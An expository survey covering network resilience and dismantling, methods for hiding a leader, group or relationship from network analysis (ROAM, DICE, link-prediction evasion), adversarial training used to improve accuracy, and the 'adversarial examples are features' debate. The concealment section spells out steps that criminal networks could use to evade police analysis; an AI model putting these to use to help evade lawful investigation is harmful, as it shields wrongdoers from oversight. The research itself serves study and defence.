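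In a **molecular graph**, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, and the model usually labels the whole molecule. Changing a bond produces a different substance. For example, ethanol and dimethyl ether consist of the same nine atoms with different bonds, but at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. A model that changes its prediction after such an edit may well be right, so a chemist would have to establish the new molecule's properties before counting the change as an error.

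## Network science: removing nodes and hiding from analysis

An attack on a graph neural network changes a few edges so that the model mislabels a node. Network scientists were already using "attack" in 2000, but they meant removing nodes until the network stopped working. Some of them later asked how people in a network could change their own ties to mislead whoever analyses it, which is much closer to evasion.

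### Random failures and targeted attacks

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges. In a *random graph*, edges join pairs of nodes at random, so most nodes have close to the average of four neighbours. In a *scale-free* network, the share of nodes with k neighbours is roughly proportional to k^(−γ), where γ is a constant. Under this power law, most nodes have few neighbours, while a few *hubs* have a great many. Such a network can arise if each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many neighbours.

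Removing a random 5 per cent of the nodes in the scale-free network left the average distance between the others unchanged, because nearly all the removed nodes had few neighbours. Removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled the distance, and removing about 18 per cent this way broke the network into small pieces. Two real networks broke apart even sooner. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes did so after losing about the best-connected 3 per cent, and a sample of 325,729 web pages after losing the best-connected 6.7 per cent.

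### When a network falls apart

A network holds together if it has a *giant component*, a connected piece that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes however large the network is. Michael Molloy and Bruce Reed found the condition for this in 1995, and Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived it again in another way. For a network whose nodes are linked at random, apart from how many neighbours each has, the condition is

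κ = (mean squared number of neighbours) / (mean number of neighbours) > 2

To see why, pick a random edge and follow it to one end. A node with ten neighbours is at the end of ten times as many edges as a node with one, so you are more likely to reach a well-connected node. The node you reach has κ neighbours on average. One of them is the node you came from, which leaves an average of κ − 1 other edges to follow. If that number is above 1, the connected piece keeps growing.

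Now remove a random share p of the nodes. Each onward edge leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − p, so the giant component survives as long as (κ − 1)(1 − p) is above 1. The threshold is therefore

p = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

In a random graph where nodes have four neighbours on average, the mean of the squared number of neighbours is 20, so κ is 20/4 = 5 and the threshold is 75 per cent.

Albert and colleagues' paper gives a threshold of about 28 per cent for the same kind of graph, which can't be right for random failures. Randomly removing 28 per cent of the nodes leaves the rest with a mean of 2.88 neighbours, and about 93 per cent of them are still connected to one another. If the best-connected nodes are removed first, the same theory gives a threshold of about 36 per cent, so the order of removal matters even without hubs. Anyone quoting the paper's thresholds should also check its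 2001 erratum.

Hubs make the difference far larger. Suppose that 98 per cent of nodes have two neighbours and 2 per cent have 102. The mean is still four, but κ is 53, and random removal destroys the giant component only once it reaches a threshold of 98 per cent of nodes. Removing only the hubs also destroys it, because a path that reaches any remaining node has at most one link to continue along, and 51 per cent of those links led to hubs.

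For a power law with γ of 3 or less, κ grows without limit as the network grows. Cohen, Erez and colleagues took γ to be about 2.5 for the Internet. For a million nodes, this gives a κ of roughly 100 and a threshold of 99 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the largest hubs. *Network robustness and fragility* used the same exponent but made nodes with more than about 100 neighbours very rare, which lowered the threshold to 83 per cent.

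A giant component can also survive without being much use. Link, LaViolette and colleagues found in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* that, after half the nodes had failed in a finite network resembling the Internet, only about a quarter of the remaining nodes were still connected to the giant component.

### Vaccination as an attack

The same mathematics applies no matter who removes the nodes or why. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) lists vaccination campaigns and police action against criminal networks alongside sabotage of power grids. A vaccinated person can no longer catch or pass on the disease, so vaccination removes a node from the contact network, and the aim is to break up the giant component.

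A network that survives random failures well is therefore bad news for a doctor. In the example with hubs, a campaign that picks people at random has to reach 98 per cent of them, but vaccinating the right 2 per cent would be enough. (This assumes that every contact passes on the disease. Real thresholds are lower because many contacts don't.)

In a food web, the nodes are species and removing a node represents an extinction. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* reports that food webs should fragment only after losing about 95 per cent of their species at random, but they fragmented after losing about 20 per cent when the best-connected species were removed first. For power grids, counting removed nodes can understate the damage because the basic model does not include cascades, in which a failed line shifts its load onto other lines that may then fail too.

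### Finding the smallest damaging set

Removing the best-connected nodes is a crude way to attack a network, because a node with few neighbours may be the only link between two halves, and it may be unnecessary to remove two hubs that have the same neighbours. *Network dismantling* is the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves no connected piece above a chosen size. A network of 50 nodes has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of nodes. The problem is NP-hard, and *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (2026) notes that greedy methods are not guaranteed to come close to the best answer.

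Many of the best methods rely on the fact that a network without loops is easy to break up. CoreHD, one of the simplest, works like this:

1. Set aside nodes with fewer than two neighbours, repeatedly, until only the part of the network that contains loops is left.
2. Remove the node with the most neighbours in that part, and return to step 1 until there are no loops.
3. Cut the remaining tree-shaped pieces until they are small enough.
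4. Put back any removed node whose return doesn't make a piece too large.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *NetBreaker*, compared 30 methods on 185 real networks with between 14 and 1.69 million nodes. The target was to leave no piece with more than 10 per cent of the original nodes. The table shows the median share of nodes that a selection of the methods removed on the networks they could handle:

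| Method | How it chooses nodes | Nodes removed (%) | Networks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 77.3 | 100 |
| Static degree | Most neighbours in the original network | 20.0 | 100 |
| Adaptive degree | Most neighbours at each step | 16.1 | 100 |
| FINDER | Strategy learned on small artificial networks | 15.3 | 100 |
| CoreHD | Breaks loops, as above | 10.7 | 100 |
| BPD | Breaks loops, using estimated probabilities | 10.7 | 98.4 |

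Removing 90 per cent of the nodes meets this target in any network, so the 77.3 per cent is not a percolation threshold. Methods based on machine learning did not consistently beat the older ones. Some came close but failed on about a tenth of the networks. CoreHD's median running time was under two seconds, while a method that uses a large language model took a median of 78 minutes and completed only 54.6 per cent of the networks.

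### How common are scale-free networks?

The results on hubs attracted attention partly because researchers believed that most real networks were scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested this on 927 datasets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4 per cent met their strictest standard, which requires an exponent between 2 and 3 and a power law that fits at least as well as the alternatives in nearly every version of the network. For 48 per cent, there wasn't even weak evidence of scale-free structure. In the final version, Broido and Clauset (2019) add that a log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail, fits most of the networks as well as a power law or better.

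Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, replied that nobody should expect real data to follow an exact power law. They required a power law only in the extreme tail, and found that 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined qualified. But they accepted exponents up to 5, and networks with exponents above 3 break apart once random failures pass a definite threshold. Their result therefore doesn't show that half of real networks are almost impossible to break through random failures.

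It is often hard to tell whether an exponent is above or below 3. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, fitted power laws to 3,440 lists of neighbour counts from Broido and Clauset's collection. In 9.9 per cent of them, changing how many of the nodes tied at the cut-off were included in the fit moved the exponent from one side of 3 to the other.

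Much of this dispute doesn't matter for robustness, because anyone who has the full list of neighbour counts can calculate κ directly, without fitting a power law. A log-normal network with large enough hubs will also survive random failures and break under attack. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, attacking hubs took about a quarter as many removals as removing nodes at random, whatever distribution the networks followed.

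### Hiding a leader

Police who want to break up a criminal network may look for its most central member, and that person has a reason to look unimportant. The three usual measures of centrality are the number of neighbours (*degree*), the average distance to everyone else (*closeness*) and how often a person is on the shortest path between two others (*betweenness*). Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016), in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, proved that finding the best way to lower closeness or betweenness with a limited number of changes is NP-hard. They then proposed a shortcut simple enough for ordinary users of social media, called ROAM ("remove one, add many"):

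1. Cut the tie to your best-connected neighbour.
2. Introduce that person to several of your other neighbours, starting with those who have the fewest ties.

Suppose a leader has 20 contacts, and the best connected of these is a deputy with 15. The leader cuts that tie and introduces the deputy to six of the leader's other contacts. The leader now has 19 contacts and the deputy has 20, so an analyst who ranks people by degree puts the deputy first. The leader can still reach the deputy through any of those six people.

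Waniek and colleagues tested ROAM on networks of the people behind the September 11, Bali and Madrid attacks, on parts of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and on artificial networks. Repeating ROAM lowered the leader's rank. They also used two standard models to simulate how far the leader's influence would spread on three of the networks. With four changes per round, the leader kept or gained influence in four of the six cases. The leader's real power may depend on things neither model includes, such as money or fear.

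### Hiding a group

*Community detection* divides a network into groups with many ties inside them and few between them. Waniek and colleagues proposed hiding a group with DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), in which members cut some ties with one another and make new ones with outsiders.

They measure success by averaging two scores between 0 and 1. The first rises as the algorithm spreads the group's members over more communities, and the second rises as those communities include more outsiders. For example, four people in a network of twelve want to hide, and the algorithm finds three communities of four. If one community consists of exactly those four people, both scores are 0. If two of them are in one community and two in another, the first score is 0.25. Those two communities also contain four of the eight outsiders, so the second score is 0.5 and the average is 0.375.

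DICE worked to varying degrees against seven detection algorithms and was least effective against Infomap. The balance between cutting and adding ties made little difference. This helps the group, because its members can cut ties with each other freely but need outsiders to accept new ones.

Later work tries to make the changes smaller or harder to notice. *The Right to Hide* (2025) hides one person's membership of a community with as little rewiring as possible. *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) keeps everyone's number of neighbours the same, since a detection system might spot a sudden change. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) hides communities from learned models. These methods could protect journalists and opposition activists under authoritarian governments, but *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood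 Search* (2023) warns that criminals could use them too. It also notes that hiding one person may have side effects on others, which its method does not account for.

### Hiding a relationship

Leaving a friendship off a website may not keep it secret, because *link prediction* estimates which unrecorded ties exist or are likely to form. Social networks use it to suggest friends. The simplest method counts how many contacts two people share.

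Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms*, tested two ways of lowering such scores. The first cuts ties to mutual friends. If Ann and Ben share four friends and Ann drops two of them, their score falls from 4 to 2. She does best to drop those who are also friends with other people whose links to her she wants to hide. The second method adds ties that raise the scores of other unconnected pairs, so that Ann and Ben fall in the ranking.

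The main test used 829,725 phone connections between 248,763 customers of a European operator. Each chosen customer tried to hide three relationships by making five changes. Cutting ties was far more effective than adding them, which did almost nothing. Hiding was harder in larger and sparser networks, which puts users of large social media platforms at a disadvantage.

Cutting ties means Ann loses two friends, or at least stops phoning them. She also has to know who Ben's friends are. If the analyst has older copies of the network, they still contain the deleted ties, so Ann would have had to avoid making those calls in the first place.

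### Concealment and faulty data

All these measures can also give wrong results when nobody is hiding anything. *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* (2018) notes that standard link prediction assumes a correctly measured network. The phone data can't fully meet that assumption because they cover only one operator's customers in four districts, so someone who mostly phones customers of other companies looks isolated.

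Data missing at random tend to make a ranking less precise, while concealment changes one chosen person's position in it. Together, the leader and deputy have 34 different ties. If the records lose a random 20 per cent of these, or about seven, the deputy has a less than 3 per cent chance of ranking above the leader. ROAM also changed seven ties, and it put the deputy above the leader. An analyst can test a ranking against random gaps by deleting ties at random and recalculating, but a ranking that passes may still be wrong if somebody chose which ties to change.

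Random gaps can still cause large errors in measures of the whole network. A survey that misses half the nodes at random changes κ as much as removing them would. For the random graph with a mean of four neighbours, κ falls from 5 to 3, and the calculated threshold falls from 75 to 50 per cent. The network looks more fragile than it is, and a health service using these data would vaccinate too few people.

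Gaps in real data are often not random. Investigators record more ties for the people they already watch, which can make a minor suspect look central without any deception. The network alone doesn't show whether a missing tie was overlooked, was hidden or never existed.

Waniek, Zhou and colleagues compared five deliberately chosen changes with five random ones across all their networks. The chosen changes hid relationships much better, especially when they removed ties. Random changes often left the relationships more exposed than before, so deleting a few contacts without a plan may be worse than doing nothing.

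## Adversarial training as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary and shifted data

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary photographs. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, was about eight percentage points less accurate than one trained normally. But Ebrahimi and colleagues' news classifier became slightly more accurate on unaltered news after training on letter swaps chosen to mislead it. Several teams have since used adversarial training mainly to make models more accurate rather than to resist attacks.

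Training on altered inputs can improve accuracy because they serve as extra examples, which make it harder for a model to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. It can also reduce accuracy, because the altered inputs differ from those the model receives in use, and a small network may be unable to fit both kinds.

### Penalising changes in the model's own prediction

Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label, because the search raises the loss for that label. *Virtual adversarial training*, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, looks instead for the small change that most alters the model's own prediction. The training program minimises

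loss on labelled examples + α × average over all examples of D(p(x), p(x + r))

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, and α sets the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical. The change r is the one of Euclidean length at most ε that makes D largest. For example, if a model gives a photograph a 90 per cent probability of "cat" and 10 per cent of "dog", and the worst small change makes these 60 and 40, the penalty is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The penalty doesn't depend on the photograph's correct label, so training can use unlabelled pictures too.

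D has its minimum at x, so its gradient there is zero and gives the search no direction. The program therefore moves x a tiny distance in a random direction, computes the gradient at that point and takes a step of length ε along it. One such step was enough in practice, so training takes at most three times as much computation as usual.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, compared this with a version that uses a random r instead of searching for one. On CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels, the test error was 6.67 per cent with ordinary training, 6.30 with random changes and 5.81 with the search, so random changes produced over two-fifths of the gain. The search mattered more when labels were scarce. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, the error was 18.56 per cent with random changes and 14.87 with the search. With 100 labelled MNIST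 digits, it was 6.81 per cent with random changes and 1.36 with the search.

The geometry of neural networks helps explain the difference. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how the boundary between two classes is far from a typical image in most random directions but very close in a few. A random change rarely points towards the boundary, so it reveals little about where the boundary is. The adversarial search finds the boundary. If the boundary runs through a dense cluster of unlabelled images, the penalty there is large, and training pushes the boundary into the gap between clusters. This helps only if images in the same cluster usually belong to the same class.

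### Separate statistics for altered images

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that much of the lost accuracy came from *batch normalisation*. Such a layer takes each internal value of the network, subtracts its average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running estimates of both for use after training.

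Suppose one internal value averages 1 on ordinary images and 3 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In an equal mixture, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41. Normalizing with these figures gives an ordinary image with a value of 1 a score of −0.71 instead of 0.

Xie and colleagues' method, AdvProp, minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss:

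average over images x of [ J(θ, x, y) + maximum over allowed changes δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

AdvProp passes ordinary images through one set of normalisation layers and adversarially altered images through another, while sharing all other weights. It discards the second set after training. On ResNet-152, a standard network, ImageNet accuracy was 79.0 per cent when training on ordinary images alone, 77.0 per cent when training on both kinds of image with shared normalisation, and 79.8 per cent with AdvProp.

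The change in accuracy also depends on the size of the network and the strength of the attack. AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the largest of eight related networks, from 84.5 to 85.2 per cent, but adversarial training with shared normalisation also raised it to 85.1. The attack budget was only 4 brightness steps, compared with 16 in earlier ImageNet experiments that had lowered accuracy. The smallest network, B0, improved from 77.3 to 77.6 per cent with a budget of 1 step but fell to 77.1 with a budget of 4.

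With the stronger attack, each update takes about seven forward and backward passes instead of one. Xie and colleagues report no ordinary network trained with that much extra computation, so their results can't show whether longer training would have done as well. They also compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, a fixed set of edits such as rotations that needs no search. AutoAugment helped the five smallest networks more, while AdvProp helped the three largest more. The extra training can still save computation when the network is used, since B6 with AdvProp was more accurate than an ordinary B7 and needs about half as much computation per image.

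### Altering word vectors and node features

An attacker has no use for a word vector that matches no word, but a training program can use one. FreeLB, the method of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), starts from a random change to a text's word vectors and takes K steps that raise the loss. PGD training would update the model using only the final point. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the points along the way:

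minimise over θ: the average over texts X of [ (1/K) × the sum over steps t of J(θ, X + δ_t, y) ]

The pass that computes the next step also gives the weight gradient, so FreeLB takes almost no more computation than PGD. Zhu and colleagues tested it while *fine-tuning* language models, or training already trained models further on a new task, on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8.

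*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied the virtual adversarial penalty to word vectors, measuring the divergence in both directions. It also penalised updates that changed the model's predictions too much. On RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.5 to 71.2 per cent.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed FLAG, a method for graphs, in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*. It works much like FreeLB, with three steps, but changes the nodes' features and not the edges. Unlabelled nodes can receive larger changes than labelled ones. On ogbn-products, a large graph of products, FLAG raised the accuracy of one common GNN from 79.45 to 81.76 per cent. A protein graph had no node features, so researchers had to construct them from the edge features. On that graph, FLAG worsened two models that used averages of the edge features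 and very slightly improved a third that used sums.

Kong and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training helps when the original features are discrete, such as the presence or absence of a word, and hurts when they are continuous. They tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the features of the Cora citation graph. Adversarial training helped without the noise but began to hurt as the noise grew. This is possibly because no real inputs lie between "word present" and "word absent", so a small change can't turn one paper into another. But AdvProp also helped with photographs, whose pixel values are close to continuous, so discreteness can't be the whole explanation.

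### Is the search worth its cost?

All these methods use more computation than ordinary training, so part of the gain might come from the computation alone, or from something simpler than a search. The table collects the most informative comparisons:

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Cheaper alternative | With the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 93.33 | 93.70 (random changes) | 94.19 |
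| CoLA, RoBERTa | 68.0 | 69.4 (longer training), 71.2 (random changes) | 71.1 (FreeLB) |
| RTE, BERT | 63.5 | 70.8 (only the limit on updates) | 71.2 (SMART) |
| ogbn-products, GNN | 79.45 | 80.64 (FLAG with fewer rounds) | 81.76 |

(CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100. The other scores are accuracies in per cent.)

Only the graph experiment directly compares adversarial and ordinary training at nearly equal training time. Kong and colleagues cut the number of training rounds until FLAG took 91 minutes, against 88 for ordinary training, and about half of the gain remained.

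Most of the CoLA row comes from Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, 2020). They kept SMART's penalty on changed predictions but replaced the search with random noise. This takes a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas FreeLB and SMART take at least twice as much. Random noise matched or beat both methods on many tasks. Giving ordinary fine-tuning more time and a corrected optimiser closed less than half of the gap on CoLA. The table slightly favours random noise, because its figure is the best of ten runs and FreeLB's is the median of five, but there is no sign that the search was worth doubling the computation.

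SMART's own experiments support the same conclusion. On RTE, removing the adversarial penalty lowered BERT's score by 0.4 points, which is too little to mean much, since Zhu and colleagues found that RoBERTa's RTE score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, removing the penalty removed 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained, so the penalty did matter there. But with RoBERTa, the best MNLI accuracy that Aghajanyan and colleagues got using random noise was 91.1 per cent, the same as SMART's.

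Fine-tuning may need less precise changes than training from scratch. A pretrained model already has useful features, and the main danger is that training on a small dataset will overwrite them. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on film reviews, then freezing it and training a single new layer for each of six other tasks. Models fine-tuned with random noise did better on these tasks than models fine-tuned normally or with SMART. Anything that limits how far the predictions move may be enough to protect the features. The direction of the change made a clear difference for Miyato and colleagues' networks, which had no such features to protect.

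### From moving inputs to moving the whole dataset

A model may also meet data that differ from its training data without anyone having altered them, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. *Distributionally robust optimisation* trains for this by considering a set of possible data distributions instead of a set of altered versions of each input:

minimise over θ: the maximum over distributions Q near P of [ the average loss on examples drawn from Q ]

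P is the distribution of the training data, and the choice of what counts as "near" determines the method. If Q may be any distribution obtained by moving each example by at most ε, this is ordinary adversarial training. If the limit applies to the *average* distance, the adversary can spend it unevenly. With 100 images and an average of 1 unit per image, it can move ten images by 10 units each and leave the other 90 alone. A program can handle this by replacing the limit with a price γ, and searching for the change to each example that maximises

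J(θ, x + δ, y) − γ × (size of δ)

The adversary then makes large changes only where they raise the loss enough to justify the price.

Another choice is to leave the examples unchanged and vary only the proportion of each kind. Suppose 95 per cent of a dataset consists of daytime photographs and 5 per cent of night-time ones. Model A gets 2 per cent of the day photographs and 40 per cent of the night ones wrong, an average error of 3.9 per cent. Model B gets 5 and 12 per cent wrong, an average of 5.35 per cent. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it favours A. If Q may contain any mixture of day and night, the worst-case error is 40 per cent for A and 12 per cent for B. Distributionally robust training minimises this worst case, so it favours B.

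The guarantee covers only the distributions in the chosen set. Neither model's figures show how it would perform on photographs taken in fog, and a small limit on pixel changes excludes a shift from day to night. A larger set covers more cases, but the model must then also handle data it will never receive in use, which can lower its accuracy on the data it does receive.

### Blur, noise and other corruptions

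Several benchmarks measure how image classifiers cope with such shifts. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Its score is an error rate relative to that of AlexNet, so lower is better. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in photographs while keeping the shapes. Xie and colleagues tested EfficientNet-B7 on all three:

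| Test | Ordinary training | Mixture, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-C, relative error (%) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | 37.7 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 21.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |

The gains are much larger on shifted data than on ordinary photographs, and separate normalisation makes a clear difference, though it hardly mattered for ordinary photographs. AdvProp improved all eight EfficientNets on all three tests, although one gained only 0.1 points on ImageNet-A.

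An average over 15 corruptions can hide losses on some of them. In 2019 Dong Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made classifiers better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. They argued that training against small pixel changes teaches a network to ignore fine detail, which noise and blur damage. The network then relies more on broad areas of light and dark, which fog and low contrast alter.

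The size of the change also matters. Halving an image's contrast around a mid-grey of 128 moves a brightness value of 228 to 178, a shift of 50 steps, while AdvProp allowed changes of at most a few steps. The training does not prevent such a large shift from altering the model's answer.

Robustness can fail to carry over even between very similar changes. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of which they had covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks could then cope with masks of a different structure but not with masks in new colours. The masks came from a fixed recipe rather than a search against the network, but the failure is the same. The networks learned to ignore the variation they saw in training, and the training masks varied little in colour.

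### Starting from a robust model

Robust training can also help with new tasks. In *transfer learning*, a developer takes a network trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and adapts it to a smaller one. The developer can freeze the network and train only a new final layer on its features, or fine-tune all the weights, which takes more compute.

More accurate ImageNet models usually transfer better, so adversarially trained ones should be a poor choice. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked whether they are, in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, using 12 new classification tasks. These are four of them, with accuracy in per cent:

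| New task | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |

Across the 12 tasks, the robust models' average advantage was 5.2 points with frozen features and 0.75 with full fine-tuning. Large gains on the two CIFAR datasets raised the frozen-feature average substantially, and the median advantage was 2.7 points. Robust models were also better starting points for systems that locate objects in a picture.

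Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness both help transfer, but that training for one reduces the other. Their comparison of networks of the same design supports this. In one design, strong adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66 to 56.78 per cent but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning from 96.08 to 97.27 per cent. Among networks trained with the same budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better.

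The best budget was a Euclidean length of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but around ten times smaller for most other tasks. Image resolution explains much of this. A CIFAR image must be enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across to fit an ImageNet network, so each original pixel becomes a block of 49. If the enlargement copies pixels, every Euclidean distance between images becomes √49 = 7 times as large. A network can then ignore changes of length 3 and still tell the classes apart, because they correspond to a length of only 0.43 in the original image. Telling two aircraft models apart, however, may depend on details that a network with the same budget has learned to ignore. When Salman and colleagues shrank all the images to 32 pixels across before enlarging them, the differences between the tasks largely disappeared.

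They leave open why robust features transfer well. One hypothesis is that these features are closer to the ones people use.

### Large pretrained models

It is unclear whether any of these gains hold in today's large models. Early results on the effect of size conflict. AdvProp helped larger image networks more, but the largest had only tens of millions of weights. FreeLB closed about 5 per cent of the gap between BERT's GLUE score and 100, but under 3 per cent of the gap for the larger RoBERTa.

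Newer models also cope with many shifts without adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 pretrained image models on shifts that included corruptions and changes of artistic style. The best model, DINOv2-G, changed from a right to a wrong answer in about 10 per cent of cases on average. It was trained on a carefully selected set of images and did slightly better than models trained on roughly 155 times as many. Better data may therefore provide much of the benefit that AdvProp offered smaller networks, although Zimmerli and colleagues did not test whether adversarial training would improve DINOv2-G further.

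Other recent work focuses more on robustness than on accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that pretrained models that were easy to attack on ImageNet were also easy to attack on new tasks when their features stayed frozen. MoCoV3, for example, lost 54 per cent of its accuracy under attack on ImageNet and 56 per cent on the new tasks. A developer who needs robustness therefore has reason to look for a robust pretrained model.

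Theory gives some reason to expect the loss in accuracy to persist. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the network behind chatbots. This simplified network learns each new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. For one family of artificial tasks, adversarial pretraining allows a sufficiently deep network to approach the lowest possible error under attack, even on tasks it has never seen. But it can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, even with unlimited data.

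## What adversarial examples reveal about model features and human perception

If robust models transfer well because their features are closer to the ones people use, ordinary models must be using different features. Adversarial examples help identify these features because each one contains a change that strongly affects a model's output but barely affects a person's judgement.

### Useful patterns that people ignore

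*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the correct label. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is *robustly useful* if that average stays above zero after an adversary has changed every image, within the perturbation budget, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images but not robustly useful.

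Suppose cats and dogs differ in two features. The visible one averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and gives the right class 84 per cent of the time. The faint one averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and gives the right class 98 per cent of the time. As in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier trained for accuracy relies mostly on the faint feature, even though a shift of 0.2 can turn the average cat's value into the average dog's for that feature but not for the visible one.

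### Learning from wrongly labelled images

The main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such patterns:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Give every training image a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, every dog becomes a "frog").
3. Make a small adversarial change to each image so that the classifier gives it the new label.
4. Train a second classifier from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
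5. Test the second classifier on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
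| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed rule is the harder test because everything visible in the training images points to the wrong answer. A classifier that had learned what the images labelled "frog" look like would call every real dog a frog and score close to zero. Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The second classifier scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also occurs in photographs of real frogs.

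In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, so vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on the training method.

The thesis could also explain why attacks transfer, since models trained on the same task should find the same faint patterns. In a test of five network designs, the first classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

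### Objections and replies

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses published by the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, Goh (2019) pointed out that the second classifier could still learn from visible features when the labels were random. If a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, random relabelling removes its connection with the labels, but pushing each image 0.1 towards its new label restores a weak one. Goh trained a linear classifier using only features that were provably robust, and it reached 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. (Goh compares this with a total of 88 per cent, which is the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3.) With the fixed rule, the same method reached only 6.81 per cent, which is below chance, so visible features don't explain the 43.7 per cent.

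In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that other adversarial examples contain nothing useful. He searched for changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained in the same way, still recognised the original class. This should remove any pattern the networks share. With each colour value changed by at most 8/255, these examples fooled the target network 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1 per cent of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, the new classifier got 2.5 per cent of ordinary test images right.

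He also built a dataset in which vulnerability can come only from poor training. Each image is all black (pixel value −1) or all white (1) with a little noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

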